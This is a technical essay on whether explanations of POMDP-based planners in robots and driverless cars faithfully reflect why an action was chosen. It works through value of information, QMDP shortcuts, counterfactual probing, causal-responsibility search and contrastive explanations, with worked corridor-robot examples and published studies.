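Ranking the POMDPs can mislead in a similar way. Suppose one POMDP recommends stopping for a child on the pavement and another recommends stopping for a lorry in the junction. An executor that picks the safest action will stop the car for either, but if the child's POMDP ranks first, the explanation names only the child. A passenger may reasonably expect the car to move off once the child has gone, but it will stay stopped because of the lorry. The inventors also allow for explanations that name several POMDPs, which would avoid this mistake.

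Nissan has patented a tool that could catch such errors. *Apparatus and method for post-processing a decision-making model of an autonomous vehicle* describes how to hold all but two observations fixed, vary those two and solve the POMDP again for each pair of values. The resulting maps show where the best action changes and how far ahead of the next best it is. But Nissan presents this as a way for engineers to correct the model, and the steps for choosing what a passenger sees don't include this check. With CW-Net, a newer system for cars that use neural networks, the car acts only on the concepts it displays, according to Motional, the driverless-car company that developed the system with MIT.

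### Choosing one statement among many

The six factors that Wray and colleagues list for their junction can combine in 320 ways, so the belief of that one POMDP could contain 320 probabilities. A program can add the relevant ones to get the probability of any factor or combination of factors, and can turn any result into an accurate sentence. The passenger hears only one or two of these sentences, so whether the explanation is faithful depends largely on the rule that selects them.

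In the corridor example, suppose the planner keeps three probabilities: 0.3 that the corridor is blocked, 0.5 that somebody is in the destination room and 0.99 that the lights are on. As before, only the state of the corridor affects the costs. The robot goes to the corner and looks, and a program fills in the reason.

| Selection rule | Stated reason for looking | Could a different probability have changed the action? |
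|---|---|---|
| The factor that an engineer named in advance | unsure whether the corridor was blocked | yes |
| The least certain factor | unsure whether the room was occupied | no |
| The most certain factor | certain that the lights were on | no |

Wang and colleagues used the rule in the top row. It works here because the engineer knew what the trip depended on and guessed correctly. The other two rules don't require that knowledge, but they fail because a planner's beliefs can be very certain or very uncertain about things that don't affect its actions.

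No rule that uses only the belief and the action can always give the right reason. Another robot could have tracks that let it drive over anything in the corridor, so that a blockage carries no penalty but interrupting a meeting carries a heavy one. It has the same three probabilities as the robot with wheels, and it also goes to the corner and looks. But it looks because it can see into the room from there and check for a meeting. The rule has to produce the same sentence for both robots, so if it produces "I looked because I was unsure whether the corridor was blocked", which is correct for the robot with wheels, it gives the wrong reason for the robot with tracks.

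The robots differ only in their costs and in what they can see from the corner, so a selection rule must account for both. One candidate is to name the hidden fact with the highest value of information. For the robot with wheels, knowing the state of the corridor is worth 3.6 seconds and knowing about the room is worth nothing. For the robot with tracks, knowing the state of the corridor is instead worth nothing.

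## Did uncertainty drive the choice, and how can one tell?

If the robot looked in order to learn something, it can sensibly explain why by naming the hidden fact with the highest value of information. But a planner can also choose an action because a blockage is likely or because a wrong guess would have serious consequences, so "because I was unsure" is true in only some of these cases, even though it sounds plausible in all of them.

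### A likely blockage and an uncertain one

Suppose the corner is closed for repairs, so the robot can't look and has to choose between the two routes. Going straight in has an expected cost of 10 + 20p and the long way costs 18, so the robot goes round whenever p is above 0.4. At p = 0.95, going in has an expected cost of 29, so the robot goes round. The explanation "I went round because I was unsure whether the corridor was blocked" would be false. The robot went round because it was almost certain of a blockage, and its small remaining doubt counted in favour of going in.

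At p = 0.45 the robot also goes round, even though the corridor is probably clear, because the long way takes 18 seconds and the corridor takes 19 on average. Going in saves 8 seconds if the corridor is clear and loses 12 if it is blocked, and a 45% chance of losing 12 outweighs a 55% chance of saving 8. This time the uncertainty did matter, because a planner that treated the more likely state as certain would have sent the robot in. But "I was unsure" is only part of the reason, since a planner that was certain of a blockage would also have chosen the long way. It is more informative to say "There was a 45% chance of a blockage, and hitting one would have taken longer than the detour."

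An engineer can test whether uncertainty drove the choice by replacing the belief with certainty about the most likely state and running the planner again. The action changes at p = 0.45 but not at p = 0.95.

Some planners always choose the action that would be best in the most likely state. According to *Finding Approximate POMDP solutions Through Belief Compression* (2011), this method is simple and has succeeded in some real applications, but it can cause substantial errors when the belief is very uncertain. *Approximation Methods for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs)* (2021) also describes a voting method, in which each possible state counts as a vote for the action that would be best in that state. At p = 0.45 both methods send the robot into the corridor, because neither weighs the 12 seconds it might lose against the 8 it might save. A planner that uses only the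 most likely state discards its uncertainty before it compares any actions, so "because I was unsure" is never a faithful explanation of its choices.

With a yes-or-no fact such as a blockage, p determines both how likely the fact is and how uncertain the planner is about it, so nobody can change the uncertainty without also changing the likelihood. A belief about a distance has a best estimate and a spread, which can be varied separately. Suppose a robot has to stop beside a parcel, and its best estimate is that the parcel is 4 metres along a shelf. The penalty is the square of the distance by which it misses. The expected penalty for stopping at u metres is then (u − 4)² plus the variance of the belief. The variance adds the same amount to every stopping point, so the robot stops at 4 metres however uncertain the planner is.

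Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, use a cost of this form. With such a cost, acting as if the estimate were correct gives the lowest immediate cost. Control engineers call this certainty equivalence. A different cost would make the spread affect the action. For example, if there were a staircase just beyond the parcel, a wider spread would make the robot stop shorter, and "I stopped short because I was unsure of the distance" would be true.

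To check whether uncertainty drove the choice, an engineer can keep the planner's best estimate fixed, widen the spread around it and rerun the planner. Choi, Dean and Sattar (2026), in *Dual Control of Linear Systems from Bilinear Observations*, compare controllers that would respond differently to this check. The standard controller calculates its action from the estimate alone, so widening the spread cannot change the action. Their own controller also uses the spread, and can accept an action that is worse for the immediate task if it leads to better sensor readings. In favourable simulated settings, it scored better on the control objective than the standard controller and produced more accurate estimates.

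### Slowing down to be safe and slowing down to see

Choi and colleagues' controller can respond to uncertainty both by avoiding risks and by trying to learn more. Engineers call the combination of steering and learning dual control. In *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, Corva (2026) traces the idea to Feldbaum, who observed that a controller of an uncertain process must both direct it towards a goal and probe it to learn how it behaves.

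Caution can even prevent learning. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes a controller that acts more weakly when it is uncertain about how the system will respond. Its uncertainty affects every action, but it doesn't choose any action in order to reduce that uncertainty. Acting weakly avoids the useless commands that a controller can give when it treats a bad estimate as correct, but it may reveal so little that the controller never learns how the system responds.

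The two uses of uncertainty can look identical to an onlooker. In *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk*, Thornton (2018) simulated a car approaching a crosswalk behind a large stationary vehicle. The planner gained 100 points for finishing the route and lost 50 for failing to yield to a pedestrian. It also lost 5 for going faster than 6 metres per second when it could not see anybody crossing. With a pedestrian hidden behind the vehicle, the car slowed to about 2 metres per second and ended up too close to the vehicle to steer round it.

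Thornton's planning method assigns no value to gaining information, and she considered it suitable because the car's "actions are not information gathering". If the car slows down, "I slowed down because somebody might be crossing" could therefore be a faithful explanation, but "I slowed down to see whether somebody was crossing" could not, though a passenger might assume it. The car in Lauri and colleagues' example slows at a junction to learn what other road users are about to do, so the second kind of explanation would be the right one for that car.

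### Two planners that look for different reasons

Thornton's method is called QMDP, and it is the shortcut mentioned earlier that treats all uncertainty as gone after the next action. Later papers credit it to Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. For each action a and each possible state s, the program calculates Q(s, a), the total cost of taking the action in that state and then continuing with the state in full view. It then averages these costs using the belief:

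Q_QMDP(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a)

The shortcut is still used because it is fast. *Vec-QMDP* (2026) applies it to real-time driving. The program samples possible futures from the belief and, after the first action, can process them in parallel because it doesn't have to connect them through later observations.

The corner is now open again, and the robot has another option: standing still for 1.2 seconds. Waiting gives the robot no information and doesn't change the corridor. At p = 0.3, a full planner and a QMDP planner both send the robot to look and calculate an expected cost of 13.4 for doing so.

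The full planner and QMDP assign different expected costs to waiting. The full planner calculates that after waiting 1.2 seconds the robot will be just as uncertain and will still have to go and look, so the expected cost is 1.2 + 13.4 = 14.6. QMDP assumes that the state of the corridor will be known after any action. The expected cost when the state is known is 12.4, so QMDP calculates the expected cost of waiting as 1.2 + 12.4 = 13.6.

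The best route without any information takes 16 seconds, and knowing the state of the corridor saves 3.6 seconds. The full planner subtracts this saving only from its time estimate for looking, and it chooses to look because the saving is more than the 1 second that looking takes. QMDP subtracts the saving from its estimates for both looking and waiting, so it chooses to look only because looking takes 0.2 seconds less than waiting.

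Changing the problem makes the difference visible:

| Situation at p = 0.3 | Full planner | QMDP planner |
|---|---|---|
| As described | looks (13.4; waiting 14.6) | looks (13.4; waiting 13.6) |
| Waiting takes only 0.8 seconds | looks (13.4; waiting 14.2) | waits (13.2; looking 13.4) |
| Someone has hung a curtain at the corner, so looking shows nothing | goes straight in (16; looking 17) | looks (13.4; going in 16) |
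| The robot learns in advance that the corridor is clear | goes straight in (10; looking 11) | goes straight in (10; looking 11) |

With the curtain in place, the QMDP robot looks and learns nothing. Because p stays at 0.3, its calculation gives the same result each time, so it keeps looking and never leaves the corner.

Both planners switch actions at the same values of p, so an engineer who changed only the belief would find no difference between them. Either robot could truthfully say "I looked because I was unsure whether the corridor was blocked" if this meant only that it would have acted differently had it been certain. But most listeners would take the sentence to mean that the robot looked to find out, which is true only of the robot with the full planner. To tell the planners apart, the engineer has to change what a look reveals and keep the belief fixed.

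Other researchers describe the same gap in QMDP. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) reports that planners of this type do not choose actions in order to gain information, and *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) calls any reduction in uncertainty under QMDP "merely incidental". The robot at the corner learns the state of the corridor, but the planner would have sent it there even if it could learn nothing by going.

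A planner can carry out a version of the curtain test while it plans. In *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026) give their planner two versions of every action, one with its normal observations and one that always returns an empty observation. Where the two have nearly the same value, the planner ignores the observations and uses the time saved to search further ahead. The comparison was designed for speed, but it would also support an explanation. In the corridor, looking has a value of 17 with its normal observations and 13.4 with an empty one. Going straight in has a value of 16, so looking is better only when it provides information.

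A planner's uncertainty can also fall without helping the task. Laouar and colleagues tested a rival method that favours observations expected to reduce uncertainty. It performed worst of all the methods on all three test problems, which they attributed to its seeking observations that had no bearing on the rewards. The explanation "I looked in order to become less uncertain" might be true of a robot running such a planner, but a listener shouldn't infer from it that the information was useful.

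A planner's formula can include a term for information that has no effect on its choice, so finding the term doesn't show that uncertainty drove the choice. In active inference, the approach that Corva studies, the planner adds a score for expected information gain to its score for reaching the goal. In Corva's smallest example, an agent either stays put or moves two units. If its sensor is equally noisy everywhere, both actions have an information score of 0.55, so the score cannot affect the choice. If the noise grows with distance from the starting point, staying scores 0.55 and moving scores 0.17, so the information score can change which action the planner chooses. "I stayed in order to learn more" could be faithful in the second setting but not in the first, even though the formula is the same.

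### The mirror world

The tests so far needed somebody to choose what to change. *Explaining the Behavior of POMDP-based Agents Through the Impact of Counterfactual Information* (Mahmud, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general method, Sequential Information Probing. It uses a copy of the POMDP, the mirror world, which is identical to the original except that the agent can see one or more of the hidden facts. The agent spends a few steps in the mirror world and then returns to the original. The difference in its performance or actions with and without this visit measures the effect of the missing information.

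A planner's choice can depend on how long its uncertainty is reduced. In one example, a car can either go straight across a junction or turn right onto a less efficient route. Its estimates of the traffic in two lanes get better while it waits and worse when it moves. The car waits and then turns right, because going straight would leave it in the middle of the junction with a poor estimate of what was coming. If it can see both lanes for one step, it still turns right but spends less time waiting. It sometimes goes straight across, but only if it can see both lanes for several steps.

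Mahmud and colleagues offer three kinds of visit:

- **Fixed length:** the agent knows exactly how many steps the visit will last and plans for it.
- **Random length:** the visit may end after any step, and the agent plans for that risk.
- **Old policy:** the agent receives the information but keeps the policy it had in the original world.

They then define the value of information as the agent's expected result with the visit minus its expected result without it. In the corridor at p = 0.3, the information is worth 3.6, as before, if the robot can't look for itself. If it can look, the information only lowers its expected cost from 13.4 to 12.4, so it is worth 1, the cost of the look it would save.

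Under this definition, the value of information in the corridor is highest when the robot doesn't look, whereas Mahmud and colleagues expect agents to be more likely to seek information with a high value. If looking took only 0.1 seconds, the robot would have an even better reason to look, but the value would fall to 0.1. If looking took 5 seconds, the robot would go straight in, and the value would return to 3.6.

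*Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (Pokharel, 2024) uses a definition that fits the question better. It compares the information-gathering action with the alternatives, so looking is worth 16 − 13.4 = 2.6. Laouar and colleagues' comparison of planning with and without observations also gives 2.6 here. This figure rises as the penalty for looking shrinks, and it is positive exactly when the robot should look.

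Mahmud and colleagues also state an upper limit for their measure, which lets them scale the values of different facts from 0 to 1. The limit is the gap between QMDP's estimate and the agent's own expected result. With the QMDP formula given above, both figures are 13.4 in the corridor, so the limit is 0, but the value of information is 1. The limit holds if QMDP's estimate is replaced with the expected result of an agent that knows the state from the start. That result is 12.4, which makes the gap 1.

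### The influence of information

The value of information describes the agent's prospects and does not refer to any particular action. Mahmud and colleagues therefore add a second measure, the influence of information, which shows how much less likely the observed behaviour would have been if the agent had known the fact. For a single action a it is

log π(a | b) − log π′(a | b′)

where π(a | b) is the probability that the original policy takes the action at belief b, and π′(a | b′) is the probability that the informed policy takes it once the belief includes the fact. They average this over the possible states and add up the steps. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits.

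Suppose the robot can look but not wait, and its policy picks the best action 98% of the time and each of the other two 1% of the time. (If the policy never took the other actions, the formula would require the logarithm of zero.) At p = 0.3 the robot looks. If it had known the state of the corridor, it would have taken one of the two routes, and the probability of looking would have dropped from 98% to 1%. The influence of information is log₂ 98, or about 6.6 bits.

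At p = 0.95 the robot takes the long way. There is a 95% chance that the information would have been "blocked", which would have changed nothing, and a 5% chance that it would have been "clear", which would have made the long way 98 times less likely. Averaged over both outcomes, the measure is only 0.33 bits. It therefore correctly supports "because I was unsure" as the reason for looking and counts against it as the reason for taking the long way.

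The exact number of bits means little for a planner that always takes its best action, because it depends on the probability someone chooses to give each of the other actions. Changing that probability from 1% to 0.01% doubles the influence for the look to 13.3 bits, although the planner is the same. Using the measure to rank facts is safer than reading it as an amount.

The measure also gives the same 6.6 bits for the QMDP robot, which would have taken the same routes if it had known the state of the corridor. Mahmud and colleagues present influence as a way to distinguish information-seeking behaviour from goal-directed behaviour. It can distinguish looking from taking a detour, but not a robot that looks to gain information from one that looks because looking is quicker than waiting.

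When several facts are hidden, the method has to divide the credit among them. Suppose the corridor has a front door with a 30% chance of being locked and a back door with a 10% chance, and either lock would block the way. If the robot can't look first, it goes in, at an expected cost of 17.4. Information about both doors is worth 4.44. Information about the front door alone is worth 3.6, and about the back door alone 1.2. These add up to 4.8, which is more than 4.44 because the two values overlap.

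Mahmud and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain. A fact's share is the average amount it adds when revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the facts. The front door adds 3.6 if it comes first and 3.24 if it comes after the back door, so its share is 3.42. The back door's share is 1.02, and the two add up to 4.44. A fact that never makes a difference, such as whether the lights are on, gets a share of zero, so this rule avoids the errors that come from naming the most or least certain fact.

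### Tests on driving models and a real car

Mahmud and colleagues tested the method on four small models of driving. They ranked the hidden facts by value of information at the start of each episode, then by how much they influenced what the car did next. They also trained neural networks to estimate the informed policies, as a substitute for exact solutions in problems with too many states. They checked how often the networks chose the same action as the original policy when nothing was revealed.

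| Driving model | Number of states | Correlation between value and influence | Agreement of the learned surrogate with the original policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn across traffic | 12 | 0.81 to 0.89 | 97.2% to 98.7% |
| Crossing of two roads | 12 | 0.42 to 0.53 | 94.5% to 98.9% |
| Traffic light and oncoming vehicle | 24 | 0.77 to 0.85 | 91.3% to 94.7% |
| Pedestrian near a junction | 36 | 0.50 to 0.69 | 93.8% to 95.1% |

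The correlations cover all three kinds of visit. They are high for the left-turn and traffic-light models, so the value of information is a good guide to which facts will affect the car's behaviour in those models. It is a much weaker guide for the other two models, where someone explaining the car's behaviour from value alone could easily pick the wrong fact.

The kind of visit also affects the ranking. The value rankings from the three kinds of visit correlated at 0.82 or more for the left turn, but for the pedestrian model, the rankings from fixed-length visits and from visits with the old policy correlated at only 0.19. Two engineers using the same method with different settings could therefore explain the same stop quite differently.

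The method solves new POMDPs to produce its explanations, so Mahmud and colleagues repeated this step 30 times to check whether the explanations changed. Their consistency score is the negative logarithm of the average squared deviation, so higher scores mean more consistent explanations, and a difference of a few points is large. For the two kinds of visit that require a new policy, a standard POMDP solver scored between 2.9 and 35.5, and the neural networks scored between 1.1 and 2.7. Mahmud and colleagues suggest using several trained networks together to reduce the variation.

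The paper describes the agreement figures in the last column as faithfulness to the original policy. These figures were between 88% and 96.5% before an extra training term that penalizes differences from the original raised them. But matching another program's actions is weaker than matching its reasons, and at 91.3% agreement the surrogate picks a different action about one time in eleven. In those cases, an explanation of the original policy's action would come from a program that would not have taken it.

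The team also installed the method in a real driverless car, which runs about 20 POMDPs at once and can update the explanation for each ten times a second. A developer screen shows a question mark over each modelled feature of the scene. The mark brightens as the value of information about that feature rises, whereas the question mark in the Nissan patent depended on how uncertain the car was.

During a test drive with a safety driver, the car stopped at a red light. It had an accurate estimate of the light's colour, so no question mark appeared. When the light turned green, the car did not move because the change was recent and the planner was still uncertain about it. A bright question mark appeared over the traffic light, with fainter ones over an oncoming vehicle.

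The bright mark convincingly explains the delay, since the car could have moved off if it had established that the light was green. But the faint marks, according to Mahmud and colleagues, meant that the oncoming vehicle would become important once the car had passed the light. The screen uses the same symbol for facts that matter now and facts that will matter later, so someone watching it could conclude that the oncoming vehicle was part of the reason the car stood still.

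### Valuable information and the reason for an action

As the oncoming vehicle shows, information can be valuable even when the uncertainty it would resolve does not affect the current action. Suppose the robot cannot look and both routes begin with the same hallway. At the start of the hallway, knowing whether the corridor is blocked is worth 3.6 seconds, but the robot would walk down the hallway either way. The explanation "I am walking down the hallway because I am unsure whether the corridor is blocked" is therefore false. Influence gives the right answer here, because the information would not change the probability of this step.

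The influence measure works poorly for the next step. At the end of the hallway, with p still at 0.3 and no chance to look, the robot enters the corridor. If it had known the corridor was blocked, it would have taken the long way, so the missing information influenced the action. But "I went in because I was unsure" would be a poor explanation. The robot went in because the corridor was probably clear, and it would have gone in more readily if it had been surer of that. Averaging over the possible answers hides this. An explanation program would have to report the answers separately, as in "I went in because the corridor was probably clear, and I would have gone round if I had known it was blocked".

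A high value of information can be a sign that the planner failed to take that value into account. Pokharel points out that planners which estimate action values from simulated trips tend to run fewer simulations of actions that gather information, since these delay the reward. Such a planner may badly underestimate the value of looking and send the robot straight in. A more careful program run afterwards would calculate that looking was worth 2.6 seconds. That result would help an engineer improve the planner, but it can't be the planner's reason for going in.

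The same problem affects any explanation that relies on a re-solved policy. The fixed-length and random-length visits replace the original policy with a new one that makes the best use of the information. If the original planner used a shortcut such as QMDP and the new policy comes from a better solver, their actions may differ because of the solver, and the method will attribute the difference to the missing fact. Mahmud and colleagues' traffic example needs the new policy, because the car will drive straight across the junction only if it expects to see the lanes for long enough. This shows how the car could behave with better sensors, which is a different question from why it turned right.

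The visit with the old policy is the better choice for that question. It changes the belief but keeps the program that made the decision, so any change in the action comes from the information. It also takes the least preparation, because nobody has to solve another POMDP. However, it wouldn't distinguish the QMDP robot from the robot with the full planner. Somebody has to put up the curtain to tell those two apart.

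## Which part of the model caused the action?

Hanging a curtain at the corner changes the planner's model of what a look can show, but not its belief. An engineer can test the present facts, the costs, the expected outcomes and the values of later states in the same way. Any of these could be the reason for an action, and a sentence may describe one of them accurately even when another was the reason.

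*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) introduces the problem through the example of a driverless car that has been stopped behind a truck for a long time. The passenger can't tell whether the car is waiting for the truck to move, waiting for a chance to pass, or malfunctioning.

Suppose two cars are in this position, both with oncoming traffic in the other lane. Either car would add 60 seconds to its trip by turning around and taking another street. Car A's planner expects the truck to leave in 20 seconds and the traffic to last five minutes. Car B's planner expects the truck to stay for an hour and a gap in the traffic to appear in 20 seconds. Both cars wait. An engineer then reruns each planner with one thing changed.

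| Change | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| None | waits | waits |
| The truck is gone | drives on | drives on |
| The other lane is clear | passes | passes |
| The truck will stay for an hour | turns round | waits |
| The traffic will last for an hour | waits | turns round |

Changes to the present facts affect both cars equally, so "I am waiting because there is a truck ahead and the other lane is busy" is true of both and doesn't answer the passenger's question. The cars respond differently only when the engineer changes what the planner expects to happen next. Those tests show that car A is waiting for the truck to move and car B is waiting for a chance to pass. If a separate safety program had stopped the car because of a fault, all five tests would still give these results, but they would explain only what the planner recommended.

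### From a decision process to a causal model

Nashed and colleagues' method covers changes to both the present facts and the planner's expectations. They start from a Markov decision process, which is a POMDP in which the agent can observe the full state. They rewrite it as a structural causal model, which is a list of variables with an equation for each that gives its value in terms of the others. They treat some variables as fixed context, which the search never returns as a cause. For example, a house fire needs oxygen, but an investigator would normally treat the oxygen as context.

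The method uses one causal model for the present facts and another for everything else. The first model keeps the policy fixed, so to change a fact such as "the other lane is busy", the method looks up the action that the same policy assigns to a different state. The second model contains the rewards, the outcome probabilities, the values of later states and the equations that turn them into a policy. To change "the truck will leave soon", the method must solve those equations again.

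Nashed and colleagues prove that, for problems with a fixed number of steps, their graph preserves the cause-and-effect relationships in the choice of action. The proof assumes that the planner solves its problem exactly. A QMDP planner, or one that simulates only five trips, does not, so an engineer would have to put that planner's own equations into the causal model. Otherwise the search could find causes of an action that an ideal planner would have taken.

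The paper covers fully observable problems and mentions POMDPs only as a possible extension. One way to extend the method is to treat the probabilities in the belief as facts about the planner's present state.

### When either of two facts was enough

Changing one fact at a time fails when the planner had two reasons that were each sufficient for its action. Suppose the corner is closed, so the robot can't look. The planner puts the probability of a blockage at 0.8, and the battery has 20 seconds of charge left, enough for the long way (18 seconds) but not for trying a blocked corridor and then going round (30 seconds). If the robot runs out of charge, somebody has to fetch it and the trip takes 600 seconds.

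| Probability of blockage | Battery | Expected time, short corridor | Expected time, long way | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | low | 482 | 18 | long way |
| 0.2 | low | 128 | 18 | long way |
| 0.8 | full | 26 | 18 | long way |
| 0.2 | full | 14 | 18 | short corridor |

The top row shows what happened. Lowering the probability to 0.2 doesn't change the action on its own, and neither does charging the battery. A test that changes one fact at a time would therefore suggest that neither fact mattered, even though the robot would have gone straight in if both had been different. The driverless car that stops for both a child and a lorry raises the same problem.

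Halpern and Pearl's definition of cause, from *Causes and explanations* (2005), handles such cases by allowing other facts to change during the test. Nashed and colleagues use it in this form. A fact is a cause of an action if:

1. The fact was true and the planner chose the action.
2. There is some setting of other facts, called the witness, under which changing the fact changes the action.
3. With the fact left as it was, applying the witness, or any part of it, doesn't change the action.

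The test of the belief uses a full battery as the witness. With a full battery, lowering the probability from 0.8 to 0.2 sends the robot into the corridor, so the belief meets condition 2. With a full battery and the probability still at 0.8, the robot takes the long way, as it did in reality, so the belief also meets condition 3. The belief is therefore a cause, and the same test with a probability of 0.2 as the witness shows that the low battery is a cause too.

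Condition 3 excludes irrelevant facts. If someone switched off the lights, charged the battery and lowered the probability to 0.2, the robot would go straight in. It would also go straight in if they made the other two changes but left the lights on, so the lights are not a cause.

An "actual cause" is a set of facts that together meet the conditions, with no fact that could be left out. The belief and the battery are each an actual cause, but the pair is not, because either fact is enough alone. Halpern's 2015 revision of the definition requires witnesses to keep their real values, which makes the pair the cause and each fact only part of it. An explanation program could use either version here if it reports both facts. For example, this explanation is faithful: "I took the long way because the corridor was probably blocked and my battery was too low to turn back, and either would have been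 enough." Leaving out the battery would mislead a listener into expecting the robot to go straight in next time if the corridor was probably clear.

The definition doesn't specify which alternatives to try. Even with a low battery, the robot would go straight in if the probability of a blockage were below about 1.4%. If the engineer allows a probability of zero as an alternative, the belief makes a difference without any witness, and the case is no longer symmetrical.

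### Searching for causes

Nashed and colleagues' main algorithm, MeanRESP, finds causes and scores them:

1. It picks a candidate, which may be one fact or a set of facts.
2. It tries witnesses, starting with none and then adding one fact at a time.
3. For each setting of the witness, it checks that the action stays the same while the candidate keeps its real value.
4. If so, it gives the candidate each of its other values and counts how often the action changes.
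5. It averages the results and divides by one plus the number of facts in the witness.

Any score above zero marks a cause. The division follows Chockler and Halpern's (2004) idea of responsibility, in which a fact is less responsible for an outcome the more other facts have to change before it matters. In the battery example, the belief and the battery each score 0.125. A two-valued fact that could change the action without a witness would score 0.5. Adding the irrelevant lights to the list of possible witnesses halves the scores for the belief and the battery to 0.0625, so the scores should not be read as amounts of influence.

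The researchers tried the algorithm on a small map where a robot can visit four goals or stop for repairs before it breaks down. In one run, the robot turned left instead of heading directly for a goal worth 90 points. The algorithm gave the robot's time to failure the highest score, 0.85, because the robot would have broken down on the way to that goal. Another run exposed a mistake in the rewards. Repairs earned the robot 2 points instead of subtracting 1, so it kept returning for service. The reward at one goal had been a cause of the robot's choice when repairs lost it a point, but no longer was, because the robot would never go there.

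An exact search quickly becomes too slow. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022), an earlier paper by the same four researchers, gives a worst-case bound for the search over present facts of about a billion steps for ten yes-or-no facts and about a billion billion for twenty. The search often stops early, so typical times are shorter, but the exact version still scaled badly when the researchers timed it for the 2025 paper.

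Their main remedy is to sample candidates, witnesses and alternative values. Sampling can't produce a false cause, because the program accepts a cause only after finding a change that meets the definition. But sampling can miss causes, especially those with low scores. After 20 samples, the chance of missing a cause that scores 0.125 is at most 7%. The program can also limit the size of witnesses, which drops the least responsible causes, or look only a few steps ahead.

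The answer also depends on the definition of cause. Nashed and colleagues compared two versions of Halpern and Pearl's definition with Shapley values on 60 states in each of four problems, including a card game and a motorway simulator. The lists of top causes differed by roughly 10% to 20% on average. Two programs that use different definitions can therefore give different reasons for the same action, even if neither has a bug.

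### What people thought of the explanations

For the 2022 paper, Nashed and colleagues showed 189 people three clips of a simulated car on a motorway. After each clip, participants ranked seven explanations by how well they would help someone understand the car. Four explanations came from the causal method and were based on present facts, rewards, outcome probabilities or future states. The other three came from older methods. All seven used the word "because".

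Participants preferred the causal explanation to an older method's when both cited present facts, when both cited rewards, and when both cited outcome probabilities. In one clip, the older method's explanation for the car moving right was that it was in the left lane. The causal explanation also included that the car was two seconds from a collision and that the right lane was empty. This explanation is better, but it is also more detailed, which may account for some of the preference. The participants could not see the planner, so their rankings measure how plausible the explanations seemed.

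Explanations based on present facts and on future states tied for first place. Only the future states would help the passenger behind the truck, since the present facts are the same for car A and car B. In a later study, Nashed and colleagues told half of about 200 people that they were passengers and the other half that they could take over the driving. The two groups differed significantly only in how they rated explanations based on future states, so the best cause to cite may depend on what the listener can do about it.

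### The fewest terms that prove the action was best

The method in *Minimal sufficient explanations for factored Markov decision processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009), one of the older ones, came second to last in the ranking. Unlike the others, it is meant to find the smallest set of terms in the chosen action's value that guarantees that the action was best. "Factored" means that the model describes each state by separate variables, so the program can split an action's value into terms, each a reward multiplied by how often the planner expects to receive it.

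Suppose the robot scores 100 points for delivering a parcel, 10 for being on time and 5 for collecting a tray on the long route. The corridor has a 30% chance of being blocked, and the robot gives up if it finds the corridor blocked.

| Term | Long way | Short corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel delivered | 95 | 70 |
| On time | 6 | 7 |
| Tray collected | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 106 | 77 |

The program tests a set of terms by giving the chosen action's other terms their worst possible value, which is zero here. The parcel term alone is worth 95, more than the corridor's total of 77, so the minimal sufficient explanation is "I took the long way because it had a 95% chance of delivering the parcel."

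This is a short, accurate proof that the long way was best, but the parcel reward didn't determine the choice. Without that reward, the long way would score 11 and the corridor 7, so the robot would still take the long way. The choice depended on the risk of a blockage, since if the robot had been certain the corridor was clear, the corridor would have scored 110 and the robot would have taken it. The explanation never mentions the blockage because the method breaks down the value of the chosen action but uses only the total for the corridor.

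Sufficient terms help someone check that the planner chose well. Someone who wants to know what would have changed the robot's action needs the terms that made a difference to the choice. A program can report both kinds, but it should not present a term as decisive just because it is sufficient.

### Comparing the action with one the user expected

People who ask why a robot did something often have an alternative in mind. In *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies*, Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg (2024) let the user draw the route they expected and compare it with the planner's policy. In their example, a robot with a limited battery searches a grid for a missing person. Its initial belief gives every cell an equal probability of containing the person, and it gets noisy readings near the person. Finding the person is worth 500 points, and visiting a cell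 of interest is worth 3.

In one run the robot found the person in a corner, and a user might ask why it hadn't gone straight up to the cell of interest and then across to that corner. Given the person's actual location, the user's route would have scored 334 against the robot's 270, but the planner did not have that location. The program therefore calculates how often each option would reach each objective, averaged over the initial belief, with early visits counting for more. The policy gets 0.731 for finding the person and 0.036 for the cell of interest, while the user's route gets 0.296 and 0.684. Multiplying these figures by the points for each objective gives totals of about 366 for the policy and 150 for the user's route.

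This answers the user's question well because it shows what the route would gain and lose. Kraske and colleagues suggest telling the user that the policy finds the person "about twice as often", but that wording could mislead, because the figures are also higher when the policy finds the person sooner.

The comparison also changes more than the direction in which the robot sets off. The user's route is a fixed list of moves, whereas the policy reacts to each reading, so part of the gap between 366 and 150 may come from the ability to react. Kraske and colleagues acknowledge that real users would change their plans as they learned more.

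In the other example, the suggested explanation is that neither option reaches the most valuable cell because of the battery. The battery has zero weight in the score comparison, and the claim about it comes from knowledge of the problem. An engineer could test that claim by giving the robot a bigger battery and rerunning the planner.

### Simulating other drives

A user may want to know which other vehicle caused a self-driving car's action. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that a structural causal model of traffic could become too large and would need frequent rebuilding. The paper's system, CEMA, needs only a program that can simulate how the traffic might develop.

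CEMA goes back to a moment before the action and simulates 100 ways in which the drive could have continued. It finds the car's purpose by comparing the average rewards in simulations where the car takes the same action with those in simulations where it doesn't. It finds the influence of other vehicles by fitting a statistical model that predicts the action from features such as "vehicle 1 is slower than us", and ranking the features by their weights. When a user asks why the car will change lanes, CEMA gives the explanation "It will decrease the time to goal", and after a follow-up question it adds that vehicle 1 will be slower.

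Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on four traffic scenes for which the designers of the car's planner had already written explanations, and its explanations agreed with the designers'. In a version of one scene with 20 vehicles and 180 features, CEMA still identified the same main causes.

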